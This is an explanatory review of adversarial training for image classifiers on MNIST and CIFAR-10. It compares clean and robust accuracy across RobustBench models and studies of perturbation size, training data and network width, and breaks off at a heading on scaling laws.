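# Robustness and accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers: evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and where people disagree with over-robust models

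## Adversarial training and the accuracies being compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a short list of animals and vehicles. Most are neural networks, and training adjusts their numerical parameters until the outputs match the labels that people gave to a large set of example pictures. In 2013 researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can make such a network mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains the network on adversarial examples so that it keeps its answer when an attacker changes the pixels. The defence usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and on some altered pictures people agree with an undefended model (one with ordinary training) rather than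 the robust one. Anyone considering the defence therefore needs to know how much accuracy is lost and whether the robust model keeps its answer in the cases where people would keep theirs.

### The two datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two small public collections of images. The older one, MNIST, contains handwritten digits. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28×28 grid of greyscale pixels with the digit centred. The original scans were pure black and white, and resizing them introduced the greys. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, where 255 is full ink. Robustness researchers divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and most pixels are at or near 0 or 1.

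CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has three colour channels, so each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers.

Small images became the test bed partly because adversarial training was so slow. It requires new altered images throughout training, and an attack of K steps multiplies the computation by roughly K+1. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put the slowdown at 3 to 30 times. A large CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, a much larger set of high-resolution photographs, two research groups had used 53 and 128 processors. Faster methods soon weakened this reason for using small images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes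 how to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, and an ImageNet one in twelve hours, though against smaller changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, still chose MNIST because it was then the only vision task on which anyone had made models robust to substantial changes.

### Measuring the size of a change

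An attacker with no limits could simply swap the picture for a different one, so every robustness figure presupposes a limit. Researchers set it with a norm, which turns the whole change to an image into one number. Three are common:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (square the change to every value, add the squares up, take the root);
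- the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

A robustness figure means little unless the norm is stated, because a change can be small in one norm and large in another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the example of switching one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off. This change has size 1 in ℓ∞, in ℓ2 and in ℓ0, which counts the pixels changed. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 instead gives a smaller ℓ∞ size of 0.1, but the ℓ2 size rises to 2.8 and the ℓ0 size to 784.

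The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Ordinary digital images use 8 bits per value and, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out, discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight of the smallest possible steps, or about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 limit on the same dataset is 0.5, which lets the attacker change a single value by half the range or every value by a little over two steps.

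On MNIST the usual ℓ∞ limit is ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. An attacker can raise a background pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lower an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7. Ink and background start so far apart that a program could undo most of the damage by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This doesn't establish whether a person would still read the same digit. Rounding fails once ε passes 0.5. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey.

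### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over pictures x with labels y. The loss is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues changed one thing in this recipe. They replaced the loss on each picture by the worst loss that any permitted change δ can produce:

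min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted changes, for instance all those of ℓ∞ size at most ε, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that raises the loss most, with the network fixed. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of adjusting θ so that even this worst loss is small. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, an attack constructs altered versions, and an ordinary training step then updates the parameters using those versions with the original labels.

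It isn't obvious that this alternation should work, because the worst change shifts whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, implies that for smooth functions one can ignore the shift and use the gradient at the worst point. But typical neural networks aren't smooth everywhere, and the attack only approximates the worst point, so Mądry and colleagues relied on their training runs, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily.

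For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ) ]

Here xᵗ is the altered picture after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value increased. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original picture or outside the range 0 to 1.

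If an MNIST pixel starts at 0.2 and ε = 0.3, its permitted range is 0 to 0.5. If the pixel has reached 0.495 and the gradient is positive, a step of 0.01 moves it to 0.505, and the projection returns it to 0.5.

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against 40 such steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the attack can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of its allowed range. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

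### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the standard test

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still gives the original label after an attack of a stated kind and size. The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure on both measures, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

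Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define it this way in *RobustBench* but note that computing it exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run attacks instead. An attack can miss a harmful change, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the ideal one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A certified model comes with a proof that, on a stated share of test images, no change within ε alters the answer. This gives a lower bound on the ideal figure, often a very cautious one.

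PGD is a less reliable test of robustness than early experiments suggested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures to two causes. The first is the fixed step size α, which suits some models badly. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the computed gradient of this loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the model passes the test without being robust. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its predictions.

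Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same procedure aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

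AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any one of its four attacks succeeds. Its settings are the same for every model, so researchers can't choose weaker ones for their own defences. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, so its figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

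RobustBench is the public ranking built on this test. Its CIFAR-10 tables use the two limits described above, ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, and list clean and robust accuracy side by side. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation each time they label an image, because such designs tend to obstruct the attacks without making the model much more robust. They also flag an entry when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, because the gradients are then probably misleading. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table and 20 in the ℓ2 table. RobustBench has no MNIST table, so MNIST figures come from individual papers with their own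 attacks and are harder to compare.

### The label that stays fixed

Robust accuracy scores every altered image against the label of the original. This is right only if no permitted change alters what people see in the picture. Papers usually state this assumption explicitly. Croce and colleagues take their limits on the changes from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same". In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write that they expect people to be unaffected by such changes "by design".

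A practical reason for proceeding this way is that no program can check whether an altered picture still looks like its original class to a human viewer, as Davis (2024) points out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai considers asking people for labels during training instead, but judges this slow and costly for methods that need as much data as current ones.

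Tramèr and colleagues drop the assumption and define two kinds of error. Their definitions use the model's label, f(x), and the human label, O(x), which is the class people give to an image as it now looks. Papers call O the labelling oracle, and it may also return "none of the classes" for an unreadable image. The definitions start from a test image x that the model labels correctly and an altered version x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

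- x* is a sensitivity example if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The model has changed its answer, and the definition takes for granted that people would not change theirs.
- x* is an invariance example if f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is one of the real classes. People have changed their answer and the model has not.

One of their pictures is an MNIST image of a 3 with 20 of its 784 pixels changed so that people read it as a 5. An over-robust model still labels it 3, and a test of robust accuracy with an ℓ0 limit of 20 pixels counts that answer as correct. If a model switched to 5, as people do, the test would mark it wrong, and the picture would meet the formal condition for a sensitivity example. The term makes sense only if it means an altered image on which the model changes its answer but people would not, and the formal condition leaves out the part about people.

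How much robustness is too much depends on the image. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change to an image x that leads people to put it in a different class. For smaller changes, keeping the original answer is correct as long as the image remains readable. An over-robust model keeps its answer even when a change is large enough to alter the human label, and training with ε above ε*(x) encourages this. Nobody can calculate ε*(x) from the pixels alone, because it depends on how people label images. Checking whether a given ε is too large therefore requires altering images and asking people what they show.

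## Benchmark comparisons on CIFAR-10

### The 2017 baseline

The most direct way to measure how adversarial training affects clean accuracy is to train the same network with and without it. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 in 2017, using a network with layers ten times wider than in the original design. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. On the 10,000 test photographs, this 7.9-point drop raised the number of errors from 480 to 1,270.

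In exchange, the network correctly classified 45.8% of the test images under a 20-step PGD attack, the strongest in the study. Its accuracy was 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 56.1% under an attack that took a single gradient step. When the attacker couldn't inspect the network and ran 7-step PGD on a separately trained copy instead, accuracy was 64.2%.

RobustBench now lists the model at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The last row of the same table is an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

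These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because even plain PGD training gives different results today. *ExGrad* (2026) reports new runs of PGD training on WideResNet-34-10, the architecture RobustBench lists for the 2017 model. (WideResNets are a common family of image networks. The first number is the depth in layers, and the second is the width as a multiple of the standard width.) Three runs averaged 85.74% clean accuracy and 51.84% under AutoAttack. That is 7.8 points more robust accuracy than in 2017 and 1.4 points less clean accuracy, presumably because the training settings differ. Clean accuracy varied between the three runs with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The 7.9-point fall in clean accuracy reported by Mądry and colleagues is much too large to be explained by variation of that size, even though they give only one figure for each kind of training.

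### The cost across the whole ranking

A single pair of networks is weak evidence of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in general, and most later papers don't include such a pair. They report the clean and robust accuracy of a new robust model and compare it with earlier robust models, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten.

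Bunzel compiled VanillaBench in July 2026 to supply the missing number for the models in the RobustBench ranking. The measure is a subtraction:

Δ = a − r

Here a is the clean accuracy of the robust model and r is the clean accuracy of an undefended reference model. Almost every Δ is negative, and a "gap" of 12 points below means Δ = −12. The choice of r matters a great deal, so Bunzel used several:

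- the best score, the median score and the median of the ten best scores on Papers with Code, a website that ranked published models;
- the best score on that website up to the year in which the robust model appeared;
- the score of an undefended model with the same architecture, or with a similar one where nobody had published a score for the same one.

| Undefended reference | Its accuracy, ℓ∞ comparison | Mean gap, ℓ∞ models | Its accuracy, ℓ2 comparison | Mean gap, ℓ2 models |
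|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best listed model | 99.50% | 12.01 | 99.50% | 7.71 |
| Best listed up to the same year | 99.50% (median) | 11.92 | 99.50% (median) | 7.70 |
| Median of the ten best | 99.28% | 11.79 | 99.28% | 7.50 |
| Median listed model | 98.90% | 11.41 | 98.90% | 7.11 |
| Same or similar architecture | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 | 95.34% (median) | 3.50 |
| Same architecture only | 96.00% (median) | 7.92 | 95.11% (median) | 4.04 |

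The average ℓ∞ model gets about 1,250 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and the best undefended model gets 50 wrong. Comparing robust models with undefended models of the same architecture removes more than a third of that gap, because many robust models use networks that no published training method would bring to 99.5%. Leaving out undefended models trained on extra data lowers the median reference accuracy by only 0.2 points and leaves the best at 99.50%.

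The ℓ2 models lose less accuracy than the ℓ∞ models. Bunzel attributes this to the weaker attack, and the geometry supports this. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Still, the two tables contain different models, so part of the difference may come from which models researchers submitted. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mean gaps are 29.5 points against the best undefended model and 17.5 against one with a matched architecture. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, the corresponding gaps are 17.9 and 8.5 points.

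The ℓ∞ average covers very different models. The largest gap, 54.8 points, belongs to a certified five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy and proven robustness on 32.24% of the test images. Without this network, the mean gap would be about 11.6 points. Four other models have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness.

The smallest gap is 4.27 points, which Bunzel credits to MixedNUTS, a combination of a robust classifier and an undefended one. But RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.19%, which would give a gap of 4.31 points. The 4.27 figure fits Adaptive Smoothing, another ensemble in the ranking, at 95.23%.

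### How well the references match

The matched-architecture comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of the training method. However, Bunzel found an exact match for only 41 of the 96 ℓ∞ models in this comparison and 9 of the 20 ℓ2 models, and used a stand-in for the rest. For WideResNet-70-16, which many of the strongest robust models use, the stand-in is WideResNet-40-8, a shallower network of half the width, with an accuracy of 95.34%. WideResNet-28-10 has a higher reference accuracy than the stand-in, 96.0%, with less than a fifth as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16. An undefended WideResNet-70-16 would probably do at least as well as these smaller networks, in which case the stand-in makes the loss of accuracy from robust training look too small.

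Bunzel argues that the stand-ins don't bias the CIFAR-10 results, because restricting the comparison to exact matches gives similar gaps (7.9 points instead of 7.6 in ℓ∞, and 4.0 instead of 3.5 in ℓ2). But this restriction also excludes the 55 ℓ∞ models that depend on stand-ins, so the two ℓ∞ averages describe different groups of models. They can't show what the gap for those 55 would be with exact references. Stand-ins also make the result for the most robust ℓ2 model hard to interpret. Its clean accuracy is 95.51%, 0.17 points above its reference. This could mean that becoming robust didn't reduce the model's accuracy, or that the accuracy of the reference, WideResNet-40-8 again, is too low.

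The year-matched comparison is meant to allow for progress in ordinary image classification, but its reference accuracy for 2018 is 93.57%, below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues had already reported for their undefended network. The reference rises to 99.37% for 2019, so the gap between it and the robust models' average clean accuracy almost doubles, from 6.4 to 12.4 points, even though that average hardly changes. The source lists contain only 20 to 22 undefended models for each CIFAR dataset, and Bunzel notes that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had trimmed them.

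The VanillaBench paper is also inconsistent in places. One figure caption puts every ℓ∞ model's clean accuracy below 64%, but the tables give an average of 87.49%. The 98 rows on RobustBench have the same average, so the tables are more reliable than the caption. According to the abstract, exact matching narrows the gap, which is true on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

### The most robust models

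The top entry in the ℓ∞ ranking is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. These are 6.5 and almost 30 points higher than the 2017 model's figures in the same table. The model still fails on 26.29% of test images under attack, though people would also relabel some of the attacked images.

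Bartoldson and colleagues trained their top model on 300 million distinct synthetic images from a generative model, 6,000 times the number of training photographs in CIFAR-10. They mixed in one real photograph for every seven synthetic images. They chose the sizes of their networks and datasets using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They also switched to a loss that balances performance on original and altered images, and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. Another model, trained only on synthetic images, still reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

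MeanSparse takes the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal values. The modified network has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so Bunzel calls it the most robust ℓ∞ model. But RobustBench ranks it second, because a stronger attack lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The added operation obstructs gradients, so the stronger attack computes them through a smooth approximation of that operation.

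The stronger attack thus left MeanSparse slightly below the network it was supposed to improve. Another MeanSparse model in the same table fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of its original network. A third, in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original. The improvement disappeared in all three cases, so most of it probably came from AutoAttack missing adversarial examples. The leading ℓ2 model also uses MeanSparse. Bunzel gives its clean accuracy as 95.51% and its robust accuracy as 87.28%, but the robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone and may also be too high.

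The ranking includes no model from after 2024. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) later replaced the output layer of several ranked networks. The usual output layer multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights for each class. Wang's layer measures the distance from those features to a prototype of each class, and this distance tends to react less to small changes in the features. On the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The other three CIFAR-10 networks in the study also gained robust accuracy and lost clean accuracy.

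It is too early to call 76.4% a new record. Wang acknowledges that the new layer switches abruptly, which obstructs gradient attacks, and so designed a special attack that works through smoother substitute models. The unmodified network scores 74.1% under this attack but 73.71% in the ranking, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The MeanSparse results are a reason to wait until other researchers have attacked the new layer. For now, 93.68% and 73.71% are the best-supported figures for the frontier.

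### One model, several costs

The top model's clean accuracy is 1.1 to 5.8 points lower than an undefended model's, depending on which undefended model is used for comparison.

| Undefended reference | Its clean accuracy | Gap to the top model (93.68%) | Extra errors per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in VanillaBench | 99.50% | 5.82 | 582 |
| Median model in VanillaBench | 98.90% | 5.22 | 522 |
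| WideResNet-28-10, score in VanillaBench | 96.00% | 2.32 | 232 |
| WideResNet-40-8, the stand-in for WideResNet-70-16 | 95.34% | 1.66 | 166 |
| WideResNet-28-10, score on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.10 | 110 |

Two of the rows are for the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, yet their scores differ by 1.2 points, more than the gap in the last row. Clean accuracy depends on the training settings as well as the architecture, and a score published elsewhere reflects the settings used there.

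The first row is the relevant one for someone choosing a classifier, since they don't have to use a WideResNet. Suppose that every attack succeeds against the undefended model and that all errors are equally bad. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall than the reference with 94.78% once attackers supply about 1.5% of the images. For the reference with 99.50%, the threshold is about 7%.

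Measuring the effect of adversarial training on this network would require an undefended WideResNet-94-16 trained with the same synthetic images and settings, which the table does not include. Such a network might well outperform the three WideResNets in the table, which are much smaller. The gaps of 1.1 to 2.3 points are therefore more likely to understate the effect of adversarial training than to overstate it.

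### What a ranking cannot separate

Differences in training data affect the whole upper part of the RobustBench ranking. Each of the ten highest entries was trained on at least 20 million synthetic images or builds on a network that was. The table's column for extra data doesn't count synthetic images consistently, and it lists the model of Bartoldson and colleagues as using no extra data. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the ℓ∞ models used additional data. According to the notes on RobustBench, another 22 models used synthetic images but aren't included in that share. The highest entry that used neither synthetic images nor extra photographs ranks 38th, with 86.10% clean accuracy and 58.09% robust accuracy.

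Differences in training data and network size can make robustness appear to improve accuracy in the ranking. The ten most robust ℓ∞ models in VanillaBench average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points more than the full set of 98, but they also had more training data than most of the others and often larger networks. Among the three WideResNet-28-10 models trained with 10 or 20 million synthetic images, clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises. Their clean and robust accuracies are 93.69% and 63.89%, 92.44% and 67.31%, and 92.16% and 67.73%. These three also differ in training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of robustness on accuracy either.

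Because the ranking orders models by robust accuracy, researchers have a reason to accept a loss of clean accuracy that other settings might have avoided. The gaps in VanillaBench reflect the models that people chose to build and publish, so a smaller loss may be possible at the same level of robustness.

The matched-architecture comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, contrary to what Bunzel writes, because data, loss function and training settings still vary between the two sides. The pair of networks from Mądry and colleagues is a better comparison because they shared both an architecture and a dataset, but it doesn't show why accuracy fell by 7.9 points. The perturbation size may have been too large, the 50,000 photographs too few or the network too small. Testing these explanations requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

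## Experiments that vary the perturbation size, the data and the network

### Larger perturbations in training

Training the same classifier twice with different values of ε shows how much clean accuracy depends on the size of the attack. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, did this on CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and at 16/255. They used four existing methods:

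- PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues introduced it;
- TRADES, which trains on the original images and adds a penalty when the model's output changes between an original and its altered version;
- AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), used here on top of TRADES, which also applies a harmful nudge to the network's own parameters at each training step;
- FAT (friendly adversarial training), which stops an attack early once it has fooled the model a set number of times.

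| Method | Training ε | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% | 24.16% |
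| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% | 29.47% |

Doubling the training ε to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy for every method, by 5.2 points for TRADES and 16.2 for PGD training. PGD training and FAT became more robust at 16/255, by 11.0 and 7.8 points under GAMA, a strong gradient attack. TRADES and AWP became less robust even at 16/255, and they lost more robustness at 8/255 than PGD training and FAT did.

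Addepalli and colleagues blame a conflict in the training objective. At 16/255 an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog". This could plausibly explain the fall in clean accuracy, but the conflict affects all four methods, so it doesn't explain why two of them gained robustness and two lost it.

The schedule for ε also affects the result. In a further experiment, Addepalli and colleagues trained a modified version of AWP twice, once with ε fixed at 16/255 and once with ε raised gradually from 4/255, reaching 16/255 only at the end. The gradual run had 77.16% clean accuracy and 24.93% robust accuracy under GAMA at 16/255, compared with 71.64% and 25.91% for the fixed run. The gradual schedule therefore gained 5.5 points of clean accuracy and lost one point of robustness, but it also exposed the model to weaker attacks, since ε averaged only about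 8.5/255 over the run. The fixed run matches the clean accuracy of AWP at 16/255 in the table but is ten points more robust under the same attack, so AWP's poor result comes partly from its training details.

At smaller ε the decline is more regular. Tsipras and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 92.20% after ordinary training, 89.64% after adversarial training with ε = 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. With ℓ2 limits of about 0.08, 0.31 and 1.25, it was 91.77%, 88.38% and 75.75%. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed high with much larger perturbations. It was 99.31% after ordinary training and 99.36% with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, a difference of five images in 10,000, and fell to 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3.

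These networks were trained only on altered images, which might itself have lowered their accuracy on unaltered ones. To check, Tsipras and colleagues filled half of each training batch with unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72%, still well below the 92.20% from standard training, and lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

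*SORA* (2026) extends the CIFAR-10 series to ε = 16/255 for four fast methods, which save training time by taking fewer gradient steps. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD, apparently with the same ε as in training.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |
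| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.62% / 43.33% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |

N-FGSM lost between eight and ten points of clean accuracy with every additional 4/255 of perturbation size. The high clean accuracies of MultiGrad and ATAS at 16/255 are misleading because these models had little or no robustness. They show signs of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to withstand the low-compute attack used in training but remains defenceless against PGD. Of the two methods that still worked at 16/255, SORA had 6.5 points more clean accuracy and 2.1 points less robustness than the other.

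Training with larger perturbations also lowered accuracy outside the standard benchmarks. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), robust models trained at 8/255 had slightly lower test accuracy than those trained at 4/255.

Addepalli and colleagues don't pursue robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10 because an attack of that size often changes what people see. They judge this by looking at examples, and find that low-contrast images change at smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones. Tsipras and colleagues likewise call it impossible to train against an ℓ∞ limit of 0.125 (almost exactly 32/255), since such changes can alter the true class. But they also call a limit of 0.3 on MNIST impossible, and they trained a network at that limit with 97.37% clean accuracy. A model can evidently learn to keep the same prediction under perturbations that the researchers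 who trained it expect to change the correct answer.

### The number of training images

Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on training sets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and with the full dataset the adversarially trained models were less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. The pattern appeared with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

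They explain the early advantage as a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant differences. Small pixel changes don't change which digit an image shows, so a network with little data benefits from learning to ignore them. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, perhaps because ignoring such changes matters less for recognising photographs.

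A linear classifier that distinguishes 5s from 7s shows why the advantage disappears. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Ordinary training gives weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, and some of these correlations are due to chance. In N training images, a pixel that carries no information still has a chance correlation of roughly 1/√N with the label, just as N coin tosses rarely come out exactly even. That is about 0.1 for 100 images and 0.01 for 10,000.

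An attacker who can shift every pixel by ε can cancel the contribution of any pixel whose correlation with the label is smaller than about ε. Adversarial training therefore gives such pixels no weight. With few training images, ignoring these pixels mostly removes noise, so clean accuracy improves. With many images, the weak correlations that remain are mostly real, so the robust classifier loses information that the ordinary one uses.

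Tsipras and colleagues compared two kinds of training on the same images and found that which kind did better depended on the number of images. This doesn't mean that extra data harms a robust model. Their largest CIFAR-10 training set was the standard one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would persist with millions of images.

### The size of the network

Mądry and colleagues tested network size on CIFAR-10 by widening every layer except the first by a factor of ten, which multiplies the number of parameters by roughly a hundred. They argue that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it must separate the whole box of permitted changes around each image from the boxes around images of other classes.

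| Training | Clean, narrow | Clean, wide | Under PGD, narrow | Under PGD, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Single-step attack | 87.4% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training with PGD lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. The narrow network's drop is close to the 12.6 points that Tsipras and colleagues found at the same ε with the same type of network. The wide network's drop was about 40% smaller than the narrow one's, but its robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher. (On MNIST, the smallest networks collapsed entirely under PGD training.) Width did not help training against a single-step attack. The wide network trained this way classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack, more than without any attack, but none under PGD.

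The training losses suggest why robust accuracy rose so little. Widening the PGD-trained network cut its loss on the attacked training images from 1.11 to 0.0218, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 98% for the correct class. The wide network had therefore learned those images almost completely, yet it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. The main obstacle was no longer a shortage of parameters, and was probably a shortage of training images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, showed for a simple mathematical model of data that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

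Later comparisons also found that network size helps clean accuracy more than robustness. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), replacing a small ResNet-20 with a WideResNet-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 76.67% to 85.85%, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.12% to 44.45%. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the same change lowered accuracy from 39.78% to 26.58% under another attack, which works on the difference between the scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

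Weak attacks can make wide networks in particular look more robust than they are. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compares CIFAR-10 networks of one design whose widths differ by a factor of 16. Under an ordinary ℓ2 PGD attack, their robust accuracies differed by 10.14 points. After the attack was corrected for vanishing losses and for places where the network isn't smooth, the difference was 0.41 points.

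Holding every other setting fixed can also hide the benefit of a wider network if those settings were chosen for a narrow one. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports results for WideResNet-34 networks trained with three weights on the robustness term of the loss. With the lowest weight, 6, the network of width 10 was slightly less robust to PGD than the one of width 5 (54.23% against 54.50%), but with the highest, 18, it was more robust (56.29% against 55.21%).

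Depth affects robust accuracy separately from width. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a WideResNet-46-15 took about as long to train as the shallower but wider WideResNet-28-20. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 percentage points higher without additional data and 0.66 points higher with it. Clean accuracy also rose as the networks grew.

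### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

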